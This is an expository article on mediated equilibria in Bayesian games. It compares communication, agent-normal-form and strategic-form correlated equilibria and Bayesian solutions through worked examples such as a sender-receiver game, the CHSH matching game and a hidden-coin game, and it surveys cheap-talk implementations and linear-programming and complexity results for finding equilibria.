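In ordinary mechanism design, the party that collects the reports also decides what happens. A seller may ask bidders for their values and then announce who gets the item and at what price. If the reports $\theta$ lead to the outcome $y(\theta)$, honesty requires only that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(\theta; y(\theta)) \mid \theta_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(\theta; y(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})) \mid \theta_i\big]$$

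for every true type $\theta_i$ and every false report $\theta_i'$. There is no $\phi$, because the bidders have nothing left to choose. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove the revelation principle for this case in a few lines. The proof is the simulation above without its last step.

The power to impose an outcome makes a large difference. Suppose the seller in the small auction gives the item away by tossing a coin. The bidders' reports don't affect the result, so neither has a reason to lie. A mediator who only advises the bidders could try to get the same result by recommending that both bid 0. A bidder with value 4 would obey, since she expects 2 from bidding 0 and would get only 1 by bidding 3. A bidder with value 10 expects 5 from obeying but would win the item for certain by bidding 3 and gain 7, so she would disobey.

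Myerson's model of a firm covers both situations, since the owner imposes some decisions and can only recommend others. Forges and colleagues show how removing parts of this model produces several familiar ones.

| Model | Private information? | Players choose actions? | Deviations to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mechanism design | Yes | No | Lying |
| Correlated equilibrium | No | Yes | Disobeying |
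| Communication equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Lying, disobeying, and both together |

If each player has only one possible type, asking for types gives the mediator no information, and a communication equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in Aumann's sense.

### A sender who always wants the same thing

The disadvantage of a mediator having to ask for types is easiest to see in a sender-receiver game, where one player has all the information and the other makes the only decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced a version in which the sender's type is a number and the two players' interests partly align. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in.

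In a simpler game, player 1's type is H or L with equal probability, and player 2 chooses h or l. Player 2 earns 1 if her action matches the type and 0 otherwise. Player 1 earns 1 if player 2 chooses h and 0 if she chooses l, whatever the type.

A mediator who knew the type could recommend h for H and l for L. Player 2 would obey and always earn 1. This rule is a Bayesian solution, because a Bayesian solution only requires that no player gain by disobeying.

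A mediator who has to ask cannot use it, because player 1 would always report H. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the mediator recommends h after the report H, and $p_L$ the probability after the report L. Player 1 wants h as often as possible. If her type is H, she is honest only if $p_H \ge p_L$. If her type is L, she is honest only if $p_L \ge p_H$. The two probabilities must therefore be equal. When player 2 obeys, her payoff is

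$$\tfrac12\, p_H + \tfrac12\,(1 - p_L) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_H - p_L) = \tfrac12 .$$

By the revelation principle, no other way of questioning player 1 can do better. Player 2 could earn the same 1/2 by guessing, so asking player 1 does not help.

The formula also shows how much a small error in player 1's incentives can raise player 2's payoff. If $p_H$ exceeds $p_L$, player 1 gains $p_H - p_L$ by lying when her type is L, which happens half the time. An ex ante guarantee of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows a difference of up to $2\varepsilon$, and player 2 can earn up to $1/2 + \varepsilon$. An interim guarantee of $\varepsilon$ allows a difference of only $\varepsilon$, so player 2 can earn at most $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the maximum is 0.55 under the ex ante guarantee and 0.525 under the interim one.

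### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Players may have nobody they trust with their private information, but they can still talk to one another before they act. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Whether it can replace a mediator depends mostly on the number of players.

Four or more players can replace the mediator with plain conversation. *Universal Mechanisms* (Forges, 1990) constructs one conversation scheme that works for every such game. If the players first receive correlated signals that are independent of their types, the scheme lets them achieve whatever they could achieve with some mediator. Imre Bárány showed how four players can generate such signals by talking, so they don't need a mediator for the signals either.

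Computer scientists reached a similar result in their work on secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate something from their private data without revealing the data. In the basic method, a player enters her type into the calculation by drawing a random straight line whose height at zero is the number that stands for her type. She then tells each player the line's height at a different point. The players calculate modulo a prime number, so that every height is equally likely. One of these heights alone therefore reveals nothing about her type, but any two determine the whole line and thus her type.

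The players can add two hidden numbers by adding their points, and they can multiply them through a longer exchange. With these two operations, they can carry out the mediator's whole calculation, including its random draws, on numbers that none of them can see. At the end, the others send each player their points for her recommended action, so only she can read it.

If one of the four sends her a false point, the other three points still lie on a line, so she can tell which one to discard. A player can also enter a false type or disobey her recommendation, but the communication equilibrium already makes that unprofitable.

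*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that players can replace the mediator by talking to each other, even if up to $k$ of them coordinate their lies and actions, as long as there are more than $3k$ players in total. Four players are therefore enough against a single cheater, and seven against a pair. This holds even if the players must behave sensibly after unexpected messages, where earlier work needed five players against a single cheater. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, there must be more than $4k$ players, partly because nobody can tell a silent player from one whose message is late.

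With three players, the trick with the lines no longer works. A player who receives a false point can see that the three points do not line up, but not which of them is wrong. The players can detect cheating but not correct it, so they need a way to deter it. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, explain that this requires a punishment strategy, a way for the other players to act that leaves a cheater worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever she does. Without one, conversation cannot replace the mediator even approximately in some three-player games, unless the players can broadcast messages that everybody is sure to receive alike.

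Even with a punishment strategy, no fixed limit on the number of rounds works for all three-player games, because the threat of punishment would stop working at some point before the end. The conversation must therefore be open-ended, although it ends after a constant number of rounds on average. An earlier proof by Elchanan Ben-Porath relied on a fixed number of rounds, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that his construction cannot work in general. The three players must also know one another's payoffs, which the scheme for four players does not require.

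### Two players

Replacing the mediator with talk is hardest for two players, because each hears everything the other says. If they have no private information, talking only lets them agree to choose randomly among Nash equilibria. The two drivers in Chicken can therefore reach a total payoff of at most about 9.33 by talking, compared with the 10.5 they got from the mediator's private recommendations.

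When one of the two players has private information, the mediator can also help by being vague. Suppose player 2 in the sender-receiver game has a third action, m, a safe compromise. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | h | m | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type H | 2, 1 | 1, 0.7 | 0, 0 |
| Type L | 1, 0 | 2, 0.7 | 0, 1 |

If player 1 can only send one message directly, player 2 always ends up choosing m. Suppose instead that some message sometimes led to h. Player 1 would always send such a message when her type was H, so any message that made L more likely would prove that her type was L. Player 2 would respond to that message with l, and player 1 would then stop sending it.

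A mediator can do better by first asking player 1 for her type. If she reports H, it recommends h or m with equal probability, and if she reports L, it recommends m. When her type is H, player 1 expects 1.5 from reporting it honestly and 1 from lying. When it is L, she gets 2 from honesty and expects 1.5 from lying. Player 2 learns from a recommendation of h that the type is H. Because the mediator sometimes recommends m for H as well, a recommendation of m leaves her believing the type is H with probability 1/3, so m gives her 0.7 and l only 0.67. Player 1 therefore reports honestly, and player 2 follows the recommendation. Player 2's expected payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.775, and player 1 gains when her type is H and loses nothing when it is L.

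The players can reproduce this with a helper who never learns player 1's type. The helper shuffles the words red, green and blue, and tells player 1 which word to say if her type is H and which to say if it is L. The third word is a spare. The helper then picks either the H-word or the spare with equal chances, and tells player 2 to choose h if player 1 says that word and m otherwise. If player 1's type is H, player 2 chooses h half the time. If it is L, player 2 always chooses m. When player 2 hears a word other than the one the helper picked, she cannot tell whether it is the L-word or the H-word, and her probability for H is again 1/3. Saying the spare word has the same effect as saying the H-word, so it gives player 1 no new way to cheat.

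Forges proved in 1985 that one message is always enough in such games, if the players first receive suitable signals of this kind. Vida and Forges extend the result to essentially every communication equilibrium of every two-player game. When both players have information, one might learn what she needs first and then stop cooperating. In their solution, the helper secretly chooses the round in which the players exchange real information. In every other round they exchange meaningless messages, and they find out which kind of round it was only after both have sent their messages. A player who sends an improper message will probably do so in a meaningless round, where the other can catch her before she has learned anything. The helper gives instructions at the start and receives no messages from the players, so it does not learn their types.

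Two players who have no helper can imitate the mediator to within any error $\varepsilon$ by using cryptography, which relies on calculations too hard for either of them to carry out. However, Abraham and colleagues prove that the expected length of the players' conversation must depend on $\varepsilon$ or, if a punishment strategy exists, on the payoffs of the game.

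## What asking for types adds and what it costs

A mediator that asks for types can do everything that a mediator handing out whole strategies can do. It can draw the same strategies in secret, ask each player for her type, and tell her only the action her strategy gives for the type she reports. A player who has no reason to depart from her strategy when she sees all of it has no reason to lie or disobey when she sees only one action. Asking helps when one player's advice should depend on another player's type, and when a player should not see the advice meant for her other types. It is a disadvantage only compared with already knowing the types, because a mediator that knows them does not have to make honesty worthwhile.

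### A matching game

Two players are each either plain or special, independently and with equal probability, and each knows only her own type. Each chooses left or right. They win by choosing the same side, unless both are special, in which case they win by choosing different sides. Each earns 1 if they win and 0 if they lose.

Suppose a mediator hands out strategies $s_1$ and $s_2$ without knowing the types. To win whenever at least one player is plain, the strategies must satisfy

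$$s_1(\text{plain}) = s_2(\text{plain}), \qquad s_1(\text{plain}) = s_2(\text{special}), \qquad s_1(\text{special}) = s_2(\text{plain}).$$

These equations make all four entries the same, so two special players also choose the same side and lose. Every pair of strategies therefore loses for at least one of the four equally likely combinations of types, so it wins with probability at most 3/4. Drawing the pair at random can't raise this limit, because the result is an average over such pairs. The limit holds whether the players see their whole strategies or only the entries for their true types.

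The players can reach 3/4 by always choosing left. This is an equilibrium, since a plain player always wins and a special player wins half the time whichever side she chooses.

A mediator that asks players for their types can raise the expected payoff from 3/4 to 1. It tosses a coin to choose player 1's side, and recommends the same side to player 2 unless both players report being special, in which case it recommends the opposite side. If both are honest and obedient, they win every time. Neither can earn more than 1, so neither has a reason to lie or disobey.

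The mediator does this without telling either player anything about the other's type. Each player hears "left" half the time whatever the two types are, so a special player who hears it still thinks the other is equally likely to be plain or special. Fujii uses this behaviour as an example of a rule that satisfies conditional independence but is not strategy-representable.

### Playing the matching game with entangled particles

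Physicists know the matching game as the CHSH game, and they use it to show how quantum mechanics differs from ordinary probability. Milchtaich (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games*, analyses it with payoffs of 1 and −1. On the scale used here, players who share a pair of entangled particles can win with probability

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.854 .$$

Each player takes one particle and measures its spin along a direction that depends on her type. The result is "up" or "down" with equal probability, and she chooses left or right accordingly. If the two directions are at an angle $\alpha$, the results agree with probability $(1 - \cos\alpha)/2$. The players choose the directions beforehand so that the angle is 45° if both are special and 135° otherwise. At 135° the results agree with probability 0.854, and at 45° they differ with the same probability, so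 the players do equally well for every combination of types. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum method does better in this game.

A player's result reveals nothing about which direction the other measured, so no information about types passes between the players. The particles also aren't a hidden draw of strategies. If each particle carried a ready answer for both directions, the answers would form two lists, and the limit of 3/4 would apply. According to quantum mechanics, a direction that nobody measures has no answer. Once a player measures one direction, she can no longer find out what the other would have given.

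In some games, but not all, players who share entangled particles can win every time. Milchtaich describes one with three players, who would win at most three quarters of the time if they used a draw of strategies instead.

### Hiding the advice meant for other types

In the matching game, the mediator needs the reports to choose the right recommendations. Asking for types can help even when a draw of strategies could produce exactly the same behaviour. The next game comes from Fujii, except that one payoff, $r$, can vary.

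A hider puts a coin in one of four boxes, and a guesser names a box or declines. The hider earns 1 unless the guesser names the box with the coin. The guesser has three equally likely types:

- Type A earns $r$ for declining, 1 for naming the right box and 0 for naming a wrong one.
- Type B earns 1/2 for naming box 4 when the coin is in box 1 or 2, and for naming box 1 when it is in box 3 or 4. She earns 0 otherwise.
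- Type C earns 1/2 for naming box 2 when the coin is in box 1 or 3, and for naming box 3 when it is in box 2 or 4. She earns 0 otherwise.

The mediator picks one of these rows with equal probability:

| Hider's box | Advice for type A | Advice for type B | Advice for type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decline | name 4 | name 2 |
| 2 | decline | name 4 | name 3 |
| 3 | decline | name 1 | name 2 |
| 4 | decline | name 1 | name 3 |

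The hider always earns 1 if everybody obeys, and types B and C always earn 1/2. None of them can do better, so only a guesser of type A might deviate. She declines if $r$ is at least as large as her chance of finding the coin, and that chance depends on how much of the row she can see.

| Mechanism | What type A can see | Her best chance of finding the coin | She obeys if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent normal form | Only her own entry | 1/4 | $r \ge 1/4$ |
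| Mediator that asks | One entry, depending on her report | 1/2 | $r \ge 1/2$ |
| Whole strategies | All three entries | 1 | $r \ge 1$ |

Her own entry is always "decline", so she learns nothing from it. If she claims to be type B and hears "name 4", she knows the coin is in box 1 or 2, and claiming to be type C also narrows it down to two boxes. If she can read the entries for both B and C, she knows exactly where it is. For example, "name 4" and "name 2" occur together only when the coin is in box 1.

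At $r = 0.4$, a guesser of type A can gain only by a double deviation, lying about her type and then disobeying the advice. She earns 0.4 if she reports honestly and declines. If she reports honestly but names a box, she expects 0.25. If she claims to be type B or C and follows the advice, she always names a wrong box and earns 0. But if she lies and then names one of the two boxes that remain possible, she expects 0.5.

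For $r$ between 1/2 and 1, the mediator can produce this behaviour by asking for types but not by handing out whole strategies. Drawing the strategies differently doesn't help, because the box determines the right advice for types B and C, and their two pieces of advice together determine the box. The same argument shows that no strategic-form correlated equilibrium gives the players the same expected payoffs when $r < 1$. The hider earns 1 on average only if the guesser never finds the coin, and the guesser earns as much as before only if type A always declines and types B and C always receive the right advice. But a guesser of type A who is handed a whole strategy can read that advice, and would use it to find the coin.

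When a mediator asks for types, a player can still choose which entry to see by choosing what to report. Asking would not have helped in the earlier game with two boxes, where type A got 0.6 for declining, because a guesser of type A could have claimed to be type B and seen the entry that named the right box. In the game with four boxes, no single entry gives the answer.

Milchtaich describes a simple way to let a player see only one entry. The mediator seals the advice for each of her types in a separate envelope labeled with that type, and lets her open only one. Choosing an envelope is a way of reporting a type, but it doesn't affect anyone else's advice. Envelopes are enough for the game with the boxes, but players using them can't win the matching game every time, because a special player's advice there has to depend on what the other player reports.

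Hiding advice can raise the best payoff only when the players' interests differ. If all players always receive the same payoff, the best combination of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, because any change that helped one player would help them all. No random draw of strategies can do better on average, however well the mediator hides its entries. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players with identical payoffs follow one coin toss if they are type I and another if they are type II. They can do this in a communication equilibrium with envelopes but not in any strategic-form correlated equilibrium. That communication equilibrium gives each player 1.375, while a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the same game gives each 2.5.

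By contrast, letting one player's advice depend on another's report can help even players with identical payoffs, as the matching game shows. Such players also have no reason to lie to a mediator trying to maximise their common payoff.

### When the mediator can check types

In the game with the boxes, a mediator that has to ask the guesser for her type needs $r$ to be at least 1/2. If it could check her type, 1/4 would be enough, because she could no longer get type B's advice by pretending to be type B. When $r$ is at least 1/4 but less than 1/2, only the requirement that she report her type honestly rules out the behaviour.

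A Bayesian solution assumes that the mediator knows the types or can verify what players report. This is plausible for only some kinds of private information. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) gives the examples of a planner who coordinates commuters with different schedules, a coordinator who assigns tasks to volunteers with different abilities, and a network that helps devices choose base stations. A network may be able to measure where a device is, but a coordinator can't easily tell whether a volunteer who says she can't do a task merely dislikes it.

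A small version of the volunteer problem shows how much the need for honesty can reduce the total value of the work. Task X is worth 3 if somebody does it, task Y is worth 2, and a second person on the same task adds nothing. Each of two volunteers can do either task with probability 0.9, and otherwise only X. Each cares about how much her own work adds to the total.

A coordinator who knows the volunteers' abilities can always choose the best assignment. If both are flexible, she tosses a coin to decide who does X and who does Y. If only one is flexible, she assigns that volunteer to Y. A flexible volunteer obeys because, if she switched, she would be doing the same task as the other volunteer and would add nothing.

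If the coordinator has to ask, a flexible volunteer can gain by claiming that she can do only X. If she is honest, she expects 2.5 when the other is flexible and gets 2 when the other is not, for an average of 2.45. If she lies, the other volunteer does Y when able, so the liar gets 3 with probability 0.9. Otherwise both do X and the liar gets 0. Her average from lying is 2.7, so she lies. Favouring one volunteer in the coin toss would only give the other a stronger reason to lie. The coordinator therefore has to accept a worse assignment in some cases to keep both volunteers honest.

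Fujii proves that a mediator that knows the types can achieve the highest possible total in every game where each player earns exactly what her choice adds to the total and the choices overlap in a similar way. In one such game, a mediator that has to ask for the types can achieve at most four fifths of the highest possible total.

### How the four kinds of equilibrium fit together

For any game and any allowed error $\varepsilon$, the rules that the four kinds of equilibrium produce satisfy

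$$\text{SF} \subseteq \text{ANF} \cap \text{COM} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{ANF} \cup \text{COM} \subseteq \text{BS},$$

where SF stands for strategic-form correlated equilibria, ANF for agent-normal-form correlated equilibria, COM for communication equilibria and BS for Bayesian solutions.

The inclusion of SF in COM is the formal version of the argument that asking never hurts. Suppose a player of type $\theta_i$ would like to report $\psi(\theta_i)$ and then play $\phi(\theta_i, a_i)$ when she hears $a_i$. With her whole strategy $s_i$ in hand, she can do the same without reporting anything, by looking up the entry for $\psi(\theta_i)$ and playing

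$$\phi\big(\theta_i,\, s_i(\psi(\theta_i))\big).$$

The other players' strategies are already fixed, so her payoff is the same either way. If she can't gain more than $\varepsilon$ with the whole strategy, she can't gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying and disobeying. The inclusions in BS hold because a Bayesian solution rules out only disobedience, which the other two definitions also rule out.

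Each inclusion is strict in some games, and neither ANF nor COM contains the other. The games discussed so far are enough to show this:

| Behaviour | SF | ANF | COM | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, $r = 1$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Boxes, $r = 0.7$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Boxes, $r = 0.3$ | no | yes | no | yes |
| Winning the matching game every time | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sender-receiver game: h for H and l for L, although the sender always wants h | no | no | no | yes |

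In the last row, the receiver's action depends on the sender's type, so no draw of strategies can produce it. If the mediator asked the sender for her type, she would lie.

Fujii credits Forges with showing the same pattern in 1993 for the players' expected payoffs in exact equilibria, and extends it to behaviour and to approximate equilibria. The original game with the boxes, where $r = 1/2$, also strengthens one of Forges's results. Forges found a game in which an agent-normal-form equilibrium and a communication equilibrium give the same payoffs, which no strategic-form correlated equilibrium can match. Forges used a different rule for each equilibrium, whereas in Fujii's game a single rule is both kinds of equilibrium.

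All four kinds of equilibrium reduce to Bayes-Nash equilibrium when the players' actions are independent given their types, because a player then gains nothing by lying about their type or seeing the advice for their other possible types.

### A finer classification

The four classes differ in whether the mediator knows the types, has to ask for them or ignores them. More classes appear if one also considers what each player's message reveals about her own type and the others', and whether the messages are random or correlated. *Implementability of correlated and communication equilibrium outcomes in incomplete information games*, an earlier paper by Milchtaich, distinguishes 14 or 15 classes of outcomes when messages may reflect the players' true types, and 15 to 17 when the players report their types themselves. Without private information there are only three classes: the outcomes players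 can reach with no messages, with independent messages and with correlated messages.

In the 2025 paper, Milchtaich picks out seven nested classes. Each class in the table below contains all the classes beneath it, and each example belongs to the class in its row but not to the class in the next row.

| How the players get their advice | Example |
|---|---|
| From a mediator that knows their types | The receiver always matches the sender's type, although the sender always wants h |
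| From a mediator that asks for types | Each player names the other's type, in a game where all payoffs are zero |
| From a mediator that asks, but whose advice tells nobody anything about the others' types | Winning the matching game every time |
| From entangled particles | Winning the matching game with probability 0.854 |
| From entangled particles, if an agent-normal-form equilibrium gives the same outcome | The game with an impossible pair of types, described below |
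| From sealed envelopes | Boxes, $r = 0.7$ |
| From a mediator that hands out whole strategies | |

Equilibria with entangled particles belong in this chain because choosing what to measure resembles choosing which type to report. A player of one type could make the measurement intended for another type, so in equilibrium she must not gain by doing so. Milchtaich proves that a mediator that asks for types can reproduce every equilibrium outcome that players achieve with entangled particles. The set of agent-normal-form equilibria does not belong in the chain, because some of them are not communication equilibria.

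The game in the fifth row depends on what happens when both players report type I, a pair of types that never occurs. Each player earns 1 if their actions match and loses 1 if they differ. Under the desired behaviour, they match 93 percent of the time if their types differ, but only 25 percent of the time if both are type II. A player of type II is therefore tempted to claim to be type I. To prevent this, the mediator must let the players match at most about 2 percent of the time when both report type I. A draw of strategies that produces the desired behaviour makes them match at least about 12 percent of the time in that case. Sealed envelopes therefore can't produce this behaviour, although an agent-normal-form equilibrium and a mediator that asks for types each can.

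This gap disappears in Fujii's classification because its rules also specify what the mediator recommends after reports that never occur when everyone is honest. Milchtaich compares only what happens for type combinations that can occur, so two different rules may count as the same outcome.

All seven classes remain distinct even in two-player games where each player has two types and two actions and both players receive the same payoff. Milchtaich also shows that the classes can differ in expected payoffs. The proof adds spectators to the game, each of whom earns 1 when one particular combination of types and actions occurs. Each spectator's expected payoff is the probability of that combination, so any change in the joint distribution of types and actions changes at least one spectator's expected payoff. This does not show that the original players earn more in a larger class.

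### One name for several equilibria

The term "Bayes correlated equilibrium" can refer to several of these classes, and sometimes to an even larger one. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris use it for situations in which the mediator may know more than all the players together, and they require only that players want to obey. Suppose a coin is hidden at random in one of two boxes, and a single player with no information has to find it. In a Bayesian solution, the mediator knows her type, but this doesn't help, so she finds the coin half the time. In Bergemann and Morris's definition, the mediator may also know where the coin is and tell her, so she can find it every time.

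This definition suits an outside observer who does not know what else the players may have learned. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) restates their main theorem, that an outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium in this sense exactly when it could arise as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium after the players receive some additional information. The definition does not describe what a mediator can achieve by asking players for their types when they may lie.

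Fu and Lin use the same name for strategic-form correlated equilibria, the smallest of the four classes. They introduce the problem by saying that bidders should be willing to report their values truthfully and follow the recommended bids, as in a communication equilibrium. This is accurate because every strategic-form correlated equilibrium remains an equilibrium if the mediator asks for values and tells each bidder only the bid that their recommended strategy assigns to the value they report. But their result on learning from samples covers only equilibria that a mediator could also implement by giving each bidder a whole strategy.

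*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026), which studies algorithms that learn to bid, instead uses "Bayesian correlated equilibrium" for Bayesian solutions, by default with the extra condition that a player's advice must not reveal anything about her opponents' types. The paper avoids working with whole strategies because the algorithms adjust the bids for each value separately, and because the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of types. Even with the extra condition, a Bayesian solution need not be an agent-normal-form equilibrium, as the matching game shows.

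Fujii uses "Bayes correlated equilibria" for all four classes, while Milchtaich calls a Bayesian solution a "correlated equilibrium". Because definitions vary, the best Bayes correlated equilibrium in the matching game gives a payoff of 3/4 in Fu and Lin's sense, but 1 in the sense of Bergemann and Morris or of Bürgermeister and colleagues.

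## Computing each kind of equilibrium when the game is known

The coordinator of the two volunteers could not use her favourite assignment, because a flexible volunteer would have falsely claimed to be able to do only task X. If the coordinator knows the prior and the payoffs, she can search all the communication equilibria for the best assignment that keeps both volunteers honest. She does this with a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The same search is much harder for a mediator that hands out whole strategies.

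### A linear programme for communication equilibria

The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(\theta; a)$ with which the mediator recommends the actions $a$ after the reports $\theta$. Let $g(\theta; a)$ be whatever the mediator wants to make large, such as the total value of the work. The programme maximises

$$\sum_{\theta} \rho(\theta) \sum_{a} \pi(\theta; a)\, g(\theta; a),$$

where the probabilities $\pi(\theta; a)$ are non-negative and sum to 1 for each $\theta$. The remaining constraints must rule out every double deviation. One could write an inequality for each false report combined with each way of responding to the recommendations, but with ten possible bids a bidder has $10^{10}$ ways to respond after each report.

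Auxiliary variables avoid this long list. For each true type $\theta_i$, report $\theta_i'$ and recommendation $a_i$, let $z_i(\theta_i, \theta_i', a_i)$ be an upper bound on what player $i$ can earn from her best action in that situation:

$$z_i(\theta_i, \theta_i', a_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \rho(\theta) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(\theta_i', \theta_{-i};\, a_i, a_{-i})\, v_i(\theta;\, a_i', a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every action } a_i'.$$

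Honesty and obedience must then pay at least as much as the sum of these bounds:

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \rho(\theta) \sum_{a} \pi(\theta; a)\, v_i(\theta; a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_i} z_i(\theta_i, \theta_i', a_i) \quad \text{for every report } \theta_i'.$$

If both sets of inequalities hold, a player cannot gain by misreporting her type, disobeying her recommendation, or doing both. Conversely, every communication equilibrium satisfies them when each $z_i$ equals the payoff from her best action. The case $\theta_i' = \theta_i$ covers a player who reports honestly and then disobeys, so only that case is needed if the mediator already knows the types. With ten bids, each pair of true and reported types now needs 10 auxiliary variables and 101 inequalities instead of $10^{10}$ inequalities.

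Both sides of the last inequality include the probability of type $\theta_i$, so allowing an interim error of $\varepsilon$ means subtracting $\varepsilon$ times that probability from the right side.

The volunteers' problem is small enough to solve by hand. When both are flexible, it is best to split the tasks by a coin toss, which gives the highest total and also rewards honesty. The coordinator's only real choice is the probability $r$ with which she sends a volunteer to task Y when the other can do only X. An honest flexible volunteer expects $2.25 + 0.2r$. If she claims that she can do only X, the coordinator always recommends X. She then expects $2.7r$ from doing X and $2 - 1.8r$ from doing Y, and the auxiliary variable must be at least the larger of the two. Honesty therefore requires

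$$2.25 + 0.2r \ge 2.7r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \le 0.9 .$$

The best choice is $r = 0.9$. One time in ten, the coordinator deliberately sends both volunteers to task X although one of them could have done Y.

| Coordinator | Highest expected total |
|---|---|
| Hands out whole strategies | 4.800 |
| Asks for abilities | 4.944 |
| Knows the abilities | 4.980 |

A coordinator who hands out strategies does best by sending the same volunteer to X and the other to Y whenever she can.

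### How fast the programmes grow

Suppose two players have ten types and two actions each. There are 100 combinations of types and 4 combinations of actions, so a communication equilibrium consists of 400 probabilities, and the programme needs another 400 auxiliary variables. But each player has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strategies, so a distribution over strategy profiles consists of $1{,}024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ probabilities.

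More generally, with $k$ types and $m$ actions for each of $n$ players, there are $(km)^n$ probabilities in a communication equilibrium and $m^{kn}$ in a draw of strategies. For two players, only the second number grows exponentially with the number of types. Both grow exponentially with the number of players:

| Players | Communication equilibrium | Draw of whole strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
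| 3 | 8,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 3.2 million | about $10^{15}$ |
| 10 | about $10^{13}$ | about $10^{30}$ |

The growth in the middle column partly reflects the size of the game. If payoffs can depend on everybody's types and actions, a full table of them has $n(km)^n$ entries, so the programme is never much larger than the table. Auctions have far shorter descriptions, because a few rules determine all the payoffs. For such games, the programme can still be far too large to solve. Fujii's algorithm avoids this problem by simulating repeated play, which requires only sampling types and looking up individual payoffs.

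### Finding one equilibrium and finding the best one

Some games have an obvious equilibrium, but their best equilibrium is very hard to find. One example is a two-player game based on a list of people, some of whom are rivals. A pair of rivals is drawn at random. Half the time the players see different members of the pair, and half the time they see the same member. A player's type is the person she sees, and her action is to assign that person to the left or the right room. Both players earn 1 if they assign the same person to the same room or two rivals to different rooms, and 0 otherwise.

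"Always left" is an equilibrium and wins half the time. To do better without asking the players whom they see, the mediator must give each player a list that assigns every person to a room. Giving both players the same list doesn't lower their chance of winning. When one player sees a person, there is an even chance that the other sees the same person, so she wins at least half the time if she agrees with the other's list and at most half the time if she disagrees. With a shared list, the players win whenever they see the same person, and also whenever the list puts the two rivals in different rooms.

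The best list is therefore the one that separates the most pairs of rivals. Finding it is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones. Choosing among lists at random cannot do better than the best list, and since the players' payoffs are identical, the best pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Finding the best equilibrium is therefore NP-hard for both the strategic form and the agent normal form. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, credit Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges with the general result that finding the best equilibrium in Bayesian games is NP-hard if the mediator receives no information.

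A mediator that asks each player whom they have seen can recommend the same room if they saw the same person and different rooms if they saw rivals, so the players always win. With three people who are all rivals of one another, no list separates more than two of the three pairs, so the best list wins only five times out of six.

Computing an equilibrium of the agent normal form becomes easy again if any equilibrium will do. If each of the two players has ten types and two actions, they become 20 agents. There are still $2^{20}$ combinations of actions, but only 40 ways to disobey, because each agent can hear either of two recommendations and do the opposite. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found a method that takes advantage of the small number of deviations. It gives each deviation a weight and searches for weights that make the weighted sum of the gains positive whatever the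 agents do.

The method is called "ellipsoid against hope" because no such weights exist. For any weights it tries, it can compute a way for the agents to randomise independently that makes the weighted gains zero or negative. This rules out those weights and many others. After a polynomial number of steps, it has collected enough of these randomisations to build a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear programme finds the right mixture. As Anagnostides and Zheng (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, the method also works for many games with a large number of players and a short description.

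It does not work for the strategic form, because the number of possible deviations grows with the number of strategies, and so exponentially with the number of types. For a fixed error, one can find a strategic-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating dynamics such as those of Peng and Rubinstein. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for high precision. For two players, the position is as follows:

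| Kind of equilibrium | Finding one to high precision | Finding the best |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic form | Open | NP-hard |
| Agent normal form | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Communication | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Bayesian solution | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

### Making the mediator a player

Zhang and Sandholm's own result extends the last column to extensive-form games, in which play follows a tree of moves and players may act several times and learn new things along the way. At each move, a player tells the mediator what she has learned and receives a recommendation. The mediator can use everything it has heard so far from any player.

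Zhang and Sandholm add the mediator to the game as an extra player whose moves are its recommendations. They fix the original players' strategies so that everyone always reports honestly and obeys. They then choose the mediator strategy that best serves the mediator's goal, among those under which no player can gain by lying or disobeying. By the revelation principle, the result is the best communication equilibrium.

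The larger game could have become exponentially large, since players can lie in many combinations. To keep it small, the tree can leave out every path on which two or more players have deviated, because an equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time. With five players who each have ten types, for example, there are 100,000 combinations of reports for each combination of true types, but only 46 in which at most one player lies. The tree can also leave out reports that contradict what the same player said earlier, since the mediator could immediately recognise them as false.

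The condition that no player can gain by deviating contains a maximum over all her possible deviations. Zhang and Sandholm replace each maximum with auxiliary variables that bound her best payoff from each point onwards, as the $z_i$ did in the programme above. This turns the whole problem into one linear programme whose size is roughly the square of the original tree's. Fujii notes that this does not help with Bayesian games with many players, because their trees are already exponentially large.

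### Why listening makes the optimisation easier

According to Zhang and Sandholm, memory explains why a mediator with more to do is easier to optimise. If a mediator remembers everything it has heard, one can describe its behaviour by the probability with which it follows each path through the game tree, and these probabilities obey linear equations. A mediator that forgets must behave the same way on all the paths it can no longer tell apart, which makes the constraints on the probabilities nonlinear.

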